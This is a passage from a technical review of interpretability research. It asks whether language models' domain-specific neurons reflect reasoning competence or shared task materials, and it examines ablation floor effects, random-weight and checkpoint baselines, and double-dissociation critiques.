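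Han and colleagues could use data from their existing runs to help test whether competence produces clusters. GPT-2 averages 9% on social reasoning, but it may do fairly well on some of those tasks and never succeed on others. If competence produces clusters, the tasks GPT-2 does better should share more neurons with other tasks in their domain. Differences in size or training couldn't explain such a pattern within a single model.

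## Can ablation serve as a control when the model already fails?

The GPT-2 control covers only the overlaps between lists of neurons. Han and colleagues don't report ablating any neurons in GPT-2, so they have no failing model to compare with their causal result that ablating one domain's neurons mainly harms tasks in that domain. Repeating the ablations in GPT-2 would provide this comparison only if researchers measured something other than accuracy, because GPT-2's accuracy on the reasoning tasks is already too low to fall much.

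### The floor effect

GPT-2 gets both answers right on only 3% of formal reasoning pairs, so ablation can lower that rate by at most 3 points, a limit known as a floor effect. The large models, by comparison, lose 32 points when researchers ablate neurons from a related formal task. We therefore couldn't tell from a small drop in GPT-2 whether its neurons are specialised.

Accuracy on single inputs seems to have more room to fall, since GPT-2 is probably near 50%, but it has a similar limit. In the extreme case of counterfactual ablation, a researcher replaces every activation in the model, which then responds exactly as it does to the alternative input. Let A_o and A_a be its normal accuracy on original and alternative inputs, g the share of pairs with both answers right, and h the share with both wrong. Accuracy on the original inputs then falls by

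A_o − (1 − A_a) = g − h

Replacing all the activations can lower GPT-2's score on formal reasoning by at most 3 points. Replacing only some of them could lower it more, but only if the others had been pushing the answer in the opposite direction.

The language tasks don't have this problem, because GPT-2 gets 77% of those pairs right. But comparing domains by accuracy would be misleading, because GPT-2 would appear to have specialised neurons only for language, no matter how its other neurons were arranged.

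### Measuring the shift in logit difference

Accuracy changes only when the logit difference crosses zero. The size of the shift is a continuous measure, so it can register an effect even if the answer stays the same. Suppose three models read that Ali won or lost a competition, and the logit difference is the score for "joyful" minus the score for "sad". In each model, a researcher ablates neurons that account for 60% of the gap between the two inputs, replacing their activations on "won" with those on "lost":

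| Model | "Won" | "Lost" | "Won" after ablation | Shift | Answer to "won" after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the pair | +1 | −1 | −0.2 | −1.2 | "sad" |
| Responds to the contrast but prefers "joyful" | +3 | +1 | +1.8 | −1.2 | "joyful" |
| Almost ignores the contrast | +2.05 | +1.95 | +1.99 | −0.06 | "joyful" |

Both failing models keep the same answer, so accuracy can't distinguish them. But the shift is 20 times larger in the failing model that responds to the contrast than in the other, and it equals the shift in the model that solves the pair.

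Dividing the shift by the original gap gives 60% in all three models. This normalization makes models with different logit scales easier to compare, but it also magnifies noise when the gap is as small as 0.1, so researchers would need to report the raw shift as well.

Mean and zero ablation might lower the logit difference from +3 to +2 on "won" and from +1 to 0 on "lost". The model would then favour "joyful" less on both inputs but distinguish winning from losing as well as before. For these methods, it is therefore better to measure the change in the gap between the two inputs' logit differences.

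Researchers could run the full set of ablations in GPT-2 if they measured shifts in the logit difference instead of accuracy. If ablating GPT-2's social neurons shifted the logit difference much more on other social tasks than on physical ones, the causal pattern found in the large models would not depend on correct answers. The task materials could then explain the pattern, although GPT-2 might also have some social ability that is hidden by a bias towards one answer.

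### Ablating neurons for an ability that GPT-2-XL lacks

An early study of this kind compared tasks within one model. Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Language Competence Neurons*, tested GPT-2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, on three associations that psycholinguists have found in people:

- Sound and shape: people tend to think that "maluma" names something round and "takete" something spiky.
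- Sound and gender: people are more likely to take a made-up name for a woman's if it ends in a vowel, as in "Although Pelcra was sick", than if it ends in a consonant, as in "Although Pelcrad was sick".
- Implicit causality: people expect "Gary scared Anna because" to continue with a fact about Gary, and "Gary feared Anna because" with a fact about Anna.

They used half of the items to select neurons and the other half for testing. A neuron's score was its activation multiplied by its gradient, which is the attribution patching formula with the alternative activation set to zero. They then set the highest-scoring neurons to zero or doubled their activations, and did the same to random neurons. These are the average logit differences on the test items, where a positive value means that the model favours the human-like answer:

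| Neurons changed | Sound and gender | Implicit causality | Sound and shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Top 5 set to zero | 0.34 | 0.24 | −0.06 |
| Top 5 doubled | 0.74 | 1.14 | −0.25 |
| 5 random neurons set to zero | 0.52 | 0.60 | −0.15 |
| 5 random neurons doubled | 0.49 | 0.61 | −0.18 |
| Top 50 set to zero | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Top 50 doubled | 1.13 | 3.47 | −0.38 |

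Unmodified GPT-2-XL clearly favoured the human-like answer on implicit causality (p < 0.001). The evidence for an association between sound and gender was borderline (p = 0.053), and there was no sign of one between sound and shape (p = 0.73). Duan and colleagues conclude that GPT-2-XL's abilities correspond to specific neurons, and that the absence of an ability indicates a lack of specialised neurons.

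The starting value of 0.13 for sound and shape is probably a mistake. With the reported standard deviation of 0.58 and 20 items, it would give a t statistic of about +1.0, but the paper reports −0.62. That fits the mean and standard deviation reported for the other half of the items:

−0.15 / (1.07 / √20) = −0.63

Changing random neurons also gave values close to −0.15, as we would expect if that was the true starting point. If it was, zeroing the top five neurons raised the average slightly and doubling them lowered it.

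A floor effect in accuracy can't explain these results, because a logit difference can fall below zero. But ablation can still show a floor effect, because removing the neurons responsible for a preference should bring the average logit difference close to zero, as zeroing the top 50 did for gender and causality. For sound and shape, the average was near zero from the start, so there was no preference to remove. The model's failure alone would lead us to expect no effect from ablation, so finding none is almost no further evidence that specialised neurons are missing.

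The doubling results are better evidence. If the selected neurons carried a weak but correct signal about shape, doubling them should have raised the average, but it fell. So the neurons that favoured human-like answers on the selection items didn't do so on new ones. With 20 test items, though, the standard error of the starting average is about 0.24, larger than most of these changes. Duan and colleagues also tested whether each average differed from zero, not whether changing the neurons affected it.

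The averages also hide effects on individual items. Zeroing the top five neurons raised the standard deviation on the sound and shape items from 1.07 (or 0.58, if the paper's figure is right) to 1.56, and zeroing the top 50 lowered it to 0.39, so these neurons evidently affected the answers. One possible reason the averages don't show this is that the model had to answer "A" or "B", with the letters counterbalanced between the shapes. A neuron that promotes "A" would help on half of the items and hurt on the other half, so removing it would change the spread but not the average. GPT-2-XL may therefore lack neurons that consistently favour the human-like answer but still have neurons that strongly affect how it answers this kind of question.

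### What random neurons control for

Ablating random neurons tests whether removing any set of neurons of the same size would do as much damage. In GPT-2-XL, random ablation did less damage, so the effects on gender and causality depended on which neurons Duan and colleagues changed.

Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, used this control in a study of four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. They looked for neurons whose probability of being active differed most across texts from six cultures, then set each culture's neurons to zero. This raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, mainly on texts from the same culture. Zeroing equal numbers of random neurons in Llama-3.1-8B had a negligible effect, so the number of neurons zeroed can't explain the result.

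Comparison with random neurons is an easy control to pass. GPT-2-XL has about 307,000 neurons, so five random neurons have less than a one in a thousand chance of including any of the top 50. Most neurons contribute little to a given answer, so nearly any method that selects active or influential neurons should do better than chance. A stricter control would match the random neurons to the selected ones by layer and typical activation. Han and colleagues' cross-domain ablations are stricter in another way, since they use neurons that scored highly on a different task.

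Comparing with random neurons also can't show why the selected ones matter. Namazifard and Galke wanted to separate culture from language, so they identified language neurons from Wikipedia articles and removed them from the lists of culture neurons. On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons remained, which they call "pure" culture neurons. But the culture texts include proverbs, slang and survey statements, which are less common in an encyclopedia. Some of the remaining neurons could respond to informal Persian, for example, instead of Persian culture. Ablating them would still have a larger effect than ablating random neurons.

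The same is true of neurons that respond to a template or an answer word in Han and colleagues' tasks. Ablating random neurons as a control also doesn't solve the floor effect in a failing model, because accuracy would barely fall whether researchers ablated random neurons or selected ones.

### Double dissociations without modules

Even a fair control would not answer an older objection, that a system without modules can produce a double dissociation. Plaut's *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995) examined a network that pronounces words through their meanings and has no separable components for different kinds of word. Damage could still impair abstract words more than concrete ones, or the reverse.

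*Commentary on Thomas* explains that the network represented concrete words with more semantic features, so they benefited more from its recurrent connections, which feed activity back into the network. Abstract words depended more on the feed-forward connections from spelling to meaning. Damaging the feed-forward connections therefore impaired abstract words more, and damaging the recurrent connections impaired concrete words more, although both kinds of word used both sets of connections.

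Chance can also produce apparent double dissociations. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, found them in a network with a single mechanism. They attribute these dissociations to the two tails of a bell curve. If performance varies enough, some cases will be unusually bad at one task and others will be unusually bad at the second.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, raise a different problem. They simulated the processor of an early games console and removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time, checking whether it could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and removing any of the other 385 stopped one or two. By the usual reasoning, a transistor whose removal stopped only Donkey Kong would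 be a Donkey Kong transistor. The microprocessor does have modules, but they don't correspond to games. Jonas and Kording call the usual conclusion "grossly misleading", because the transistors implement simple functions, such as adding, that a particular game happens to need.

Bullinaria (2005) gives the main reply to Plaut in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, arguing that many double dissociations in early networks arose because the networks were so small that single neurons acted as modules. When he and Chater avoided such artefacts, damage to networks without modules produced only single dissociations, with regular items surviving better than irregular ones. He concedes one exception, which is that general damage to a network without modules can produce a true double dissociation between common irregular items and rare regular ones. Bullinaria considers his disagreement with Plaut mostly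 one of terminology, which seems reasonable because two sets of connections with different roles could count as modules under a loose definition.

He also explains how to recognise a resource artefact, in which two tasks depend differently on one shared resource. Suppose light damage leaves arithmetic at 90% and grammar at 70%, and heavy damage leaves arithmetic at 20% and grammar at 40%. The weaker task changes from grammar to arithmetic, but the lightly damaged system is better at both, so these results don't suggest separate modules. They would suggest separate modules only if each system were better than the other at one of the tasks.

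Han and colleagues' ablations in the large models mostly meet this requirement. They ablated equal numbers of neurons, and performance on each domain's tasks fell more when that domain's neurons were removed than when others were, though the difference isn't statistically clear for social reasoning. The averages cover every combination of tasks, so they aren't selected extreme cases. The rubber band example shows the same crossover, but it comes from one question put to one model and may not be typical.

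Chater denies that double dissociation can, in general, reliably uncover cognitive structure, but he thinks even a single dissociation can challenge particular theories. What a dissociation shows then depends on the details of the case and on other evidence. Interpreting a missing dissociation takes the same care. In Saha and colleagues' tanh networks, even a search for the best way to assign single units to the two tasks gave an index of only 0.08, while rotating the activations into new combinations gave 0.37. So finding no effect from ablating single neurons in GPT-2 wouldn't rule out specialised combinations of them.

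The microprocessor objection is the hardest to answer for the language models. Jonas and Kording expected that a transistor's importance for one game would not carry over to others, but Han and colleagues found that neurons listed for one task often matter for other tasks in its domain. This is evidence of a shared function, though the function may be narrower than the domain. Neurons that detect whether an event is good or bad could be necessary for most of the social tasks without being a module for social reasoning, just as an adder may be necessary for several games. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would be more informative if the processor repeated a single operation. For language models, the equivalent would be to ablate these neurons on a task that requires only telling good events from bad ones, without inferring anyone's thoughts or feelings, such as judging whether a storm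 damaged a roof or missed it.

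## Which other baselines separate competence from training, size and chance?

GPT-2 differs from the six large models in size, design and training as well as in competence. Other baselines change fewer things at once:

| Baseline | What stays the same | What goes | What clusters in the baseline would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | architecture, size, test materials | everything the model learned | The architecture and the words in the prompts are enough to produce clusters |
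| Random weights in some layers | the same, plus the other layers' weights | what those layers learned | Clusters don't depend on what those layers learned |
| Shuffled domain labels | the network and its lists of neurons | the link between lists and domains | The observed clusters could be due to chance |
| Earlier checkpoints (copies saved during training) | architecture, size, test materials | later training, and competence at some tasks | Clusters form before competence, if the model still fails |
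| Smaller models of the same family | general design, usually the training data | size, and competence at some tasks | Clusters don't need size, or competence if the model fails |
| Training without one domain | architecture, size, amount of training | texts from the domain, and competence in it | Clusters need neither |

None of these baselines removes only competence. The last three come closest, but they have the least evidence so far.

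### Testing a result against random networks

Random networks suit the test that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes, unlike a single model such as GPT-2, because researchers can draw as many as they like from the same family. B random networks and the trained network give B + 1 results, and p is the share of these that are at least as high as the trained network's. The smallest possible p is therefore 1/21, or 0.048, when B = 20, and 0.0099 when B = 100.

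The score for the clusters could be the within/cross ratio. If two of 20 random networks had a ratio at least as high as the trained model's, p would be 3/21, or 0.14, and we couldn't rule out that the architecture and the prompts produce the clusters by themselves. Running 20 random networks on 49,000 minimal pairs, with three passes per pair, would take about three million passes but no training.

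The paper applies the test, with B = 100, to probes, which are simple models that predict a property of the input from a network's activations. Probes on every trained layer of BERT predicted whether a film review was favourable much better than guessing. Yet none did significantly better than probes on the same layer of the random networks. When the probes predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only those on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the same layers of the random networks.

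A third experiment kept the trained word vectors of Pythia-160m and randomised only the layers above them. A probe on the word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance in places' map locations. After the random layers, this fell to about 38%. The final layers of the trained model did significantly better than the random ones, but much of the location information a probe could find there was already in the word vectors. A comparison with chance alone would have made all of that information seem to come from the trained layers.

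### Random weights don't test for competence

If 20 random networks have no clusters and p is 0.048, we can conclude that training produced the clusters, but a random network lacks much more than competence. For example, it has no feature for whether an event is good or bad that could link its social tasks. "Won" and "lauds" have unrelated vectors in a fully random network, even though both describe something good.

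The materials explanation therefore predicts almost the same result as the competence explanation. If random networks would have no clusters with probability 0.95 under competence and 0.9 under materials, the likelihood ratio is

0.95 / 0.9 = 1.06

Someone who had thought the two explanations equally likely should now be 51% confident in competence. (The probabilities are illustrative.)

Finding clusters in random networks would be more informative. A random network gives the same word the same vector every time, so tasks that share exact words could cluster together, most easily when they share both an edit and a pair of answers. Such clusters would be strong evidence that the materials matter.

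### What survives in random networks

In *Modularity in Transformers*, Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024) compared Mistral 7B with one randomly initialised copy. For each kind of text, such as medical abstracts, emails or code, they looked for neurons with a high ratio of activity on that text to activity on general text. (Their printed formula inverts this ratio, probably by mistake.) They measured the overlap between two lists of these neurons as the share of one list that also appears on the other, and used the top 1% of neurons to compare the two networks.

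Kinds of text with a high overlap in the random copy also tended to have a high overlap in the trained model. Pochinkov and his co-authors call this a "definite correlation" but don't give a coefficient, so we can't tell how much of the pattern persists. Training also changed the pattern considerably. Overlaps generally fell, but closely related texts, such as PubMed abstracts and full PubMed articles, kept their overlap or gained some.

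Pochinkov and colleagues take the persistence as evidence for a weak version of the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a random network already contains useful subnetworks that training then refines. Shared vocabulary seems a simpler explanation. If a random neuron responds strongly to words common in medical writing, it will appear on the lists for both PubMed abstracts and PubMed articles, even if it isn't useful for anything.

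Even a model with random weights can have units that look selective for language. *Brain-Like Language Processing via a Shallow Untrained Multihead Attention Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2024) selected the 4,096 units in each model that responded most strongly to sentences compared with strings of non-words, and used them to predict people's brain responses to language. GPT2-XL's average score over five datasets was 0.15 untrained and 0.21 trained. LLaMA-2-7B scored higher untrained (0.24) than trained (0.18).

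Most of the untrained models' success came from attention, which mixes information from several tokens. Averaging the tokens' vectors instead did nearly as well. So a network that can't complete a sentence can still contain "language units" whose activations resemble activity in the brain's language network.

Random networks did much worse when the analysis contrasted similar texts. In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) examined T5, an older language model from Google, and Switch Transformer, a mixture of experts. They scored each neuron on how well its activation alone could make each of 576 distinctions. Of these, 529 were between two senses of a word, 39 were between true and false facts of some type, and 8 came from standard language benchmarks. For each distinction, they listed the top-scoring 1% of neurons in each layer.

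In the trained networks, lists for distinctions of the same type overlapped much more than lists for different types. In the random networks, every average overlap was about 1%, the level expected by chance for lists of this length. A neuron that responds to medical vocabulary in general doesn't help tell two senses of a word apart, so it isn't included in the lists.

Most of the minimal pairs that Han and colleagues used are even tighter contrasts. I expect random copies of their large models to have weak clusters at most, which is another reason we could infer little about competence from an absence of clusters there.

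### Baselines for chance

The same study of T5 includes a useful warning about tests against chance. Zhang and colleagues divided each layer's neurons into groups and tested whether a group contained more specialised neurons than we would expect if they were scattered at random. They used a threshold of p < 0.001, so about one group in a thousand should pass by chance. These are the shares that passed:

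| Network and grouping | Word senses | Facts | Benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, random groups | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Trained weights, random groups | 25.2% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Trained weights, groups of related neurons | 33.8% | 21.4% | 12.0% |

A quarter of the random groups in the trained network looked specialised for word senses. The test treats the distinctions as independent, but in a trained network, a neuron that is good at one is often good at others, so a few such neurons can make a random group pass. The meaningful comparison is between the last two rows, and it shows that the evidence for groups specialised in word senses is much weaker than it looks.

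A shuffle should therefore keep as much of the network's ordinary structure as possible. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues did this for six mixture-of-experts models in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026). They listed the neurons that contributed most when a model processed texts from one domain, such as mathematics, medicine or code. Two samples of text from the same domain might produce similar lists just because the router sends both to the same experts. To test this, they made random lists with the same number of neurons from each expert as the real ones. The real lists overlapped 22 to 40 percentage points more than this baseline, depending on the model.

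In an ordinary transformer, the equivalent baseline would use random lists with the same number of neurons in each layer as the real ones. Han and colleagues' lists are concentrated in the middle and late layers, which raises the overlap expected by chance. But even if every listed neuron came from the same quarter of the layers, random lists would overlap by only about 0.2%, instead of 0.05%. The large models' overlap across domains is 3.0%, so the concentration in certain layers explains very little of it.

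A baseline with random weights in only some layers is harder to interpret. If researchers randomised the middle layers of a large model, the later layers would receive inputs unlike any from training, and the model would probably fail at everything, including grammar. Keeping only the trained word vectors, as in the experiment with place names, is easier to interpret because it tests whether learned similarities between words could produce the clusters without any learned processing. In Qwen2.5-32B, clusters based on the average word vectors of the prompts barely matched the domains, so these similarities alone probably don't produce the clusters, although those averages leave out the edits and most of the answers.

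### Following specialisation through training

Checkpoints come closer to a test of competence because the architecture and size stay the same while the model improves. If neurons specialise before a model can do the tasks, specialisation can't depend on that ability. Researchers have followed several kinds of specialisation in this way:

| Study | What specialised | When | Compared with task performance |
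|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | groups of neurons that make similar distinctions | groups settled after about 15% of training, neurons after about 75% | not compared |
| Zhou and colleagues | neurons active on one domain's texts | by 20 billion tokens | not compared |
| Nakagi and colleagues | neurons that track the correct answer | after about 300 billion tokens | with it |
| *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* | neurons with unusual output distributions | within about 50 billion tokens | with grammatical accuracy |

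Zhang and colleagues ranked groups and neurons by how well they made each distinction, and counted a ranking as settled when it correlated at 0.9 between one checkpoint and the next. They conclude that a coarse modular structure forms first and individual neurons take on their functions later. Random groups of the same size settled more slowly than the real ones, so the noise removed by averaging many neurons can't be the only reason groups settled sooner than neurons. Without accuracy at each checkpoint, though, we can't tell whether the structure came before the abilities.

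In the mixture-of-experts models, the domains separated very early. After 20 billion tokens, two samples from the same domain shared about 71% of their listed neurons, compared with 21% for different domains, and the gap stayed stable after that. These percentages aren't comparable with the overlaps between tasks that Han and colleagues report, because two samples of mathematical text are almost a repeat of the same measurement, whereas addition and syllogisms are different tasks.

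Zhou and colleagues also found a large effect of format. The lists for multiple-choice questions and for tasks requiring a written answer on the same content shared only 35% of their neurons, averaged over models and cutoffs. Two samples in the same format shared 61% to 67%, so changing the format alone removed nearly half of the overlap. This is some of the most direct evidence that task structure affects which neurons an analysis selects, although their method measures how much a neuron contributes to processing a text, not whether it helps the model choose the right answer.

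In *Triple Phase Transitions*, Nakagi, Tada and colleagues (2025) measured both accuracy and specialisation in OLMo-2 and two similar models, each with about 7 billion parameters, at 18 to 28 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they tested the model on four sets of multiple-choice questions and measured how well the correct option predicted each neuron's activation at the last token.

They describe three phases. Between about 1 and 10 billion tokens, the models began to follow the format of the questions, and accuracy rose. It then stagnated until about 300 billion tokens. After that, accuracy rose sharply again, and more neurons in the later layers tracked the correct option.

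So specialisation accompanied performance in this study, but the measure almost guarantees that. A neuron can't track the correct option unless the model has worked out which option is correct or a superficial cue reveals it. We would expect this result whether or not models develop separate neurons for separate domains.

The more relevant finding is that, in one late layer of OLMo-2, how well a neuron tracked the answers in MMLU (exam questions on many subjects) was highly correlated with how well it tracked them in ARC (school science questions), with r = 0.864. Neither was much correlated with how well it tracked them in CommonsenseQA (questions on everyday knowledge), with r = 0.03 for both. This could reflect a difference between academic and everyday knowledge. It could also reflect answer format, which Nakagi and colleagues list as a possible reason, since most MMLU and ARC questions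 have four options and CommonsenseQA questions have five.

*Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) followed the 1% of neurons whose outputs were furthest from a normal distribution at the end of training. Across checkpoints, these neurons' average distance from normal correlated with the model's accuracy on a grammar test. This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the paper selected neurons that were far from normal at the last checkpoint. Their distance had to rise at some point, and any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated.

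Together, these studies are weak evidence that some specialisation comes before competence. The mixtures of experts already had distinct neurons for different domains after 20 billion tokens, when OLMo models at a similar point in training were midway through their stagnation. But the studies used different models and measures, and a model that can't answer exam questions may still have learned to predict medical or mathematical text fairly well.

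### Smaller relatives and missing domains

Smaller models from the same family would be a better control than GPT-2 because they usually share the larger models' general design and training data. Han and colleagues included two sizes of Qwen2.5, but both can do most of the tasks. A much smaller Qwen2.5 model would fail more of them, though it would still have fewer neurons and layers.

Checkpoints can help separate size from competence. Suppose a small, fully trained model and an early checkpoint of a large one both solve 40% of the social pairs. If competence determines clustering, their social clusters should be about equally strong. If size matters more, the large model's clusters should be stronger.

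Differences in post-training can also affect a comparison between two models. Zhou and colleagues found that neuron rankings changed more during the first step of post-training, fine-tuning on example answers, than during later steps, when they hardly changed. The rank correlation across the first step was 0.97 in one model family and 0.85 in another. Researchers should therefore compare two models only if both have been through this step or neither has.

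A model trained without one domain would differ from an ordinary model only in that domain. Existing models allow a similar comparison between languages. OLMo-2 was trained mainly on English, while LLM-jp, which is about the same size, was trained on a roughly equal mix of Japanese and English. When Nakagi and colleagues gave both models questions in both languages, OLMo-2 went through the three phases only in English, whereas LLM-jp went through them in both. Neither model size nor the Japanese questions themselves can explain this difference.

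However, leaving texts out of a model's training reduces its familiarity with the materials as well as its competence. OLMo-2 fails Japanese questions partly because it processes Japanese poorly, so it is unsuitable for testing the materials explanation. A model trained without any stories about people would have the same problem with the social tasks.

Researchers could separate competence from exposure by fine-tuning two copies of a model that fails a group of tasks. Both copies would train on the same questions, one with the correct answers and the other with those answers shuffled among the questions. Both would be exposed to the same vocabulary, templates and answer words, but only the first could learn the rule that connects questions to answers. If the tasks formed a cluster only in the first copy, exposure to the materials couldn't be the reason. The test would have to use new questions,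 because the second copy might memorise its wrong answers.

### A matched design

The best test with existing models would follow one large model through its training. OLMo-2-32B is a natural choice, because it is one of the six large models and its developers have published checkpoints. The design has four requirements:

- The same minimal pairs at every checkpoint, including pairs that the model gets wrong. Keeping only correct pairs would change the test materials as the model improves.
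- Lists of the same length at every checkpoint, such as the top 0.1% of neurons.
- New lists at each checkpoint. In the mixture of experts OLMoE, the rankings of neurons at the first and last checkpoints correlated at only 0.34, and *Representational drift in a code model* (2026) reports that a model's behaviour can settle while the neurons that carry it do not.
- Accuracy and overlap for each domain separately, so that researchers can plot one against the other.

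Such a plot would hold size, architecture and materials constant, but not the amount of training. Overlap and accuracy might both rise just because the model gets better at everything. Comparing domains helps here, because a model learns them at different times. Let the overlap gap be the average overlap within a domain minus its overlap with other domains. Researchers could then fit

overlap gap = α_domain + τ_checkpoint + β × accuracy

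The term α_domain accounts for constant differences between domains, such as how uniform their templates are. The term τ_checkpoint accounts for changes that affect all domains equally. What remains for β is whether a domain's cluster becomes more distinct when the model learns that domain in particular. For example, with invented numbers:

| | Language: accuracy | Language: overlap gap | Physical: accuracy | Physical: overlap gap |
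|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 75% | 9 | 5% | 4 |
| Later checkpoint | 80% | 10 | 75% | 12 |
| Change | 5 | 1 | 70 | 8 |

Physical reasoning gained 65 more points of accuracy than language did and 7 more points of overlap gap, so

β = 7 / 65 ≈ 0.11

or about one point of overlap gap for every nine points of accuracy. If the physical gap had risen only from 4 to 5, β would be zero, and learning the domain would have made no difference to its cluster.

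Four domains are too few for a precise estimate, and neighbouring checkpoints are too similar to count as independent. Fitting the statistical model to the 46 tasks, using each task's overlap with the rest of its domain, would be better. Several training runs of the same language model would also help.

Early checkpoints would have the same noise problem as GPT-2, so researchers would have to leave out any checkpoint where two halves of a task's pairs give very different lists of neurons.

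I would look first at checkpoints from the stagnation phase, when the 7-billion-parameter models could already follow the format of the questions but made little progress in answering them. A checkpoint from this phase might represent the test materials well and still fail the reasoning tasks, as a control should. Clusters in such a checkpoint would be strong evidence for the materials explanation. Finding no clusters, despite reliable lists, would support the competence explanation far more than the GPT-2 result does.

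*Pre-carved Niches* (2026) comes close to this design. It applied the attribution patching method of Han and colleagues to early training steps of Pythia-410M, using 14 tasks from the same four domains. Its estimate of how training was changing the model's error went from −0.29 to −1.77 for language but stayed within 0.05 of zero for physical and social reasoning. The neuron lists changed abruptly only in language. In physical reasoning, the within/cross ratio was about 1.02, meaning almost no cluster, and was between 0.8 and 1.25 at 81 of 85 steps.

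The paper's working hypothesis is that the lists change only in domains the model is learning. The results fit this, with one small exception. Two physical tasks, on elasticity and buoyancy, briefly shared more neurons around steps 19 to 23, when the ratio reached 1.65, and then separated again. But learning here means a fall in the model's error, which can happen long before the model gets any answers right. And after so few steps, a model can barely represent a physical question, such as one about a rubber duck, so the materials explanation doesn't predict a physical cluster either.

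Larger models in the same family may be more informative. *Pre-carved Niches* also reports that a physical cluster is absent at 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters and first appears at 2.8 billion, though it describes this as relayed evidence and plans further experiments to test it. All three models belong to the Pythia family, so comparing them avoids most of the differences between GPT-2 and the large models. The comparison would favour the competence explanation if the 2.8-billion-parameter model were also the first to solve the physical tasks, and the materials explanation if that model had the cluster but still failed them.

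## Do models that solve the tasks always use separate neurons for them?

No, small recurrent networks can solve the same tasks equally well with or without separate neurons, and studies of language models have found separate units for some abilities but not for others. So competence isn't sufficient for neuron-level modularity, although it may be necessary.

Han and colleagues concluded from GPT-2 that modularity depends on a model's ability to do the tasks. They claim that this ability is necessary for modularity, so a competent model without modules wouldn't contradict them on this point, though it would count against their broader suggestion that intelligent systems tend to be organised into these modules.

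### Recurrent networks with the same accuracy

The clearest counterexample comes from recurrent networks studied by Saha and colleagues. They ablated separate groups of units for two unrelated tasks and found a clear double dissociation in networks with softplus activations, but none in networks with tanh. Both kinds of network had 256 units and reached more than 95% accuracy on all eleven tasks, so size and accuracy can't explain the difference.

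Their double dissociation index compares the damage that each ablation should do with the damage it does to the other task:

index = smaller intended drop − larger collateral drop

A negative result counts as 0. In another experiment, networks judged either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a cue, and normally got 87.2% right on both. Ablating the part for motion lowered accuracy by 36.4 points on motion and 3.6 on colour. Ablating the part for colour lowered it by 31.4 points on colour and 2.6 on motion. The index is therefore

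0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278

Guessing gives 50% on these judgements, so even perfect ablations that reduced the network to guessing would score only about 0.37.

Two functions can be separate without having separate neurons. Suppose task A depends on a quantity a, task B depends on a quantity b, and two neurons have the activations

z_1 = a + b

z_2 = a − b

Ablating either neuron damages both tasks. But z_1 + z_2 depends only on a, and z_1 − z_2 depends only on b, so a researcher could remove one combination and spare the other task. Saha and colleagues therefore test for modularity at three levels:

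- Unit: they sort the neurons into groups without mixing their activations. This is neuron-level modularity.
- Orthogonal: they rotate the activations into new combinations at right angles to one another, and ablate groups of combinations. The example above is modular at this level.
- Linear: they can also stretch and skew the activations. This is necessary when the directions for a and b aren't at right angles, as in z_1 = a + b and z_2 = b.

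The tanh networks had separate functions for the two unrelated tasks, but not separate neurons. They scored 0.00 at the unit level, 0.37 after a rotation and 0.47 after a general linear map. Each level allows everything the previous one does.

The separation seems to be a property of the networks rather than a result of using flexible maps. Saha and colleagues tried random maps with the same amount of stretching in the motion and colour networks, which gave an average index of 0.0009, compared with 0.261 for the fitted maps. Maps that they fitted to shuffled answers scored 0.010. When two of the eleven tasks shared part of their computation, even the best linear map scored only about 0.05.

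The activation function may matter because a softplus unit's output is almost zero whenever its input is strongly negative, so the unit can be inactive during a task. A tanh unit's output is close to zero only for a narrow range of inputs. Neurons in current language models can usually be almost inactive too, so they may behave more like softplus units. The tanh networks show that a model can solve the tasks without using separate neurons for them, but we can't infer from them that many large language models do this.

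Saha and colleagues also looked for separate grammar and meaning in language models by splitting a model's internal vector for each sentence into two parts and testing which part was better at finding sentences with the same grammar. On a scale where 1 is complete separation, the grammar part's advantage in GPT-2 XL was 0.00 when they only sorted units, 0.85 after a rotation and 0.95 after a linear map.

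The GPT-2 XL result is weaker evidence than the recurrent network results. Neither part was ablated, so we don't know whether GPT-2 XL uses the separation. The units were also entries in the vectors that pass between layers, not feed-forward neurons. Arora and colleagues needed far fewer components to explain subject-verb agreement when they used neurons instead of entries in the feed-forward output, so GPT-2 XL could have neuron-level modules that this test would miss.

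### Separate neurons for languages but not for school subjects

*Decodable But Not Detachable* examines when a domain has neurons that can be removed without harming other domains. It compares two sets of domains in three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The first set is English, Spanish, Chinese and code, and the second is quantitative subjects, biomedicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science.

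The measure is a neuron's share for each domain, which is its average activation on that domain, ignoring sign, divided by the sum of its averages on all four. A neuron that averages 6 on Chinese and 1 on each of the other three has a share of 6/9, or 67%, for Chinese. A neuron with no preference has a share of 25% for each domain.

Depending on the model, between 0.65% and 1.14% of neurons had a share above 60% for one of the languages or code. None of the 939,008 neurons in the three models specialised strongly enough in a school subject to pass that threshold. A simple classifier could still identify a question's subject from the activations more than 85% of the time, so they contained that information.

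The researchers then zeroed the 2% of neurons with the highest shares for each domain, and subtracted the effect of zeroing the same number of random neurons. For the languages and code, they measured loss, which is higher when a model gives the correct next token a lower probability. Average loss rose by 1.82 to 3.37 nats in the domain whose neurons they zeroed, and by less than 0.01 in the others. The most extreme result was in Mistral 7B, where zeroing the Chinese neurons raised the loss by 8.58 nats on Chinese and 0.013 on English. The increase on Chinese makes the correct token about 5,300 (e^8.58) times less probable on a typical prediction.

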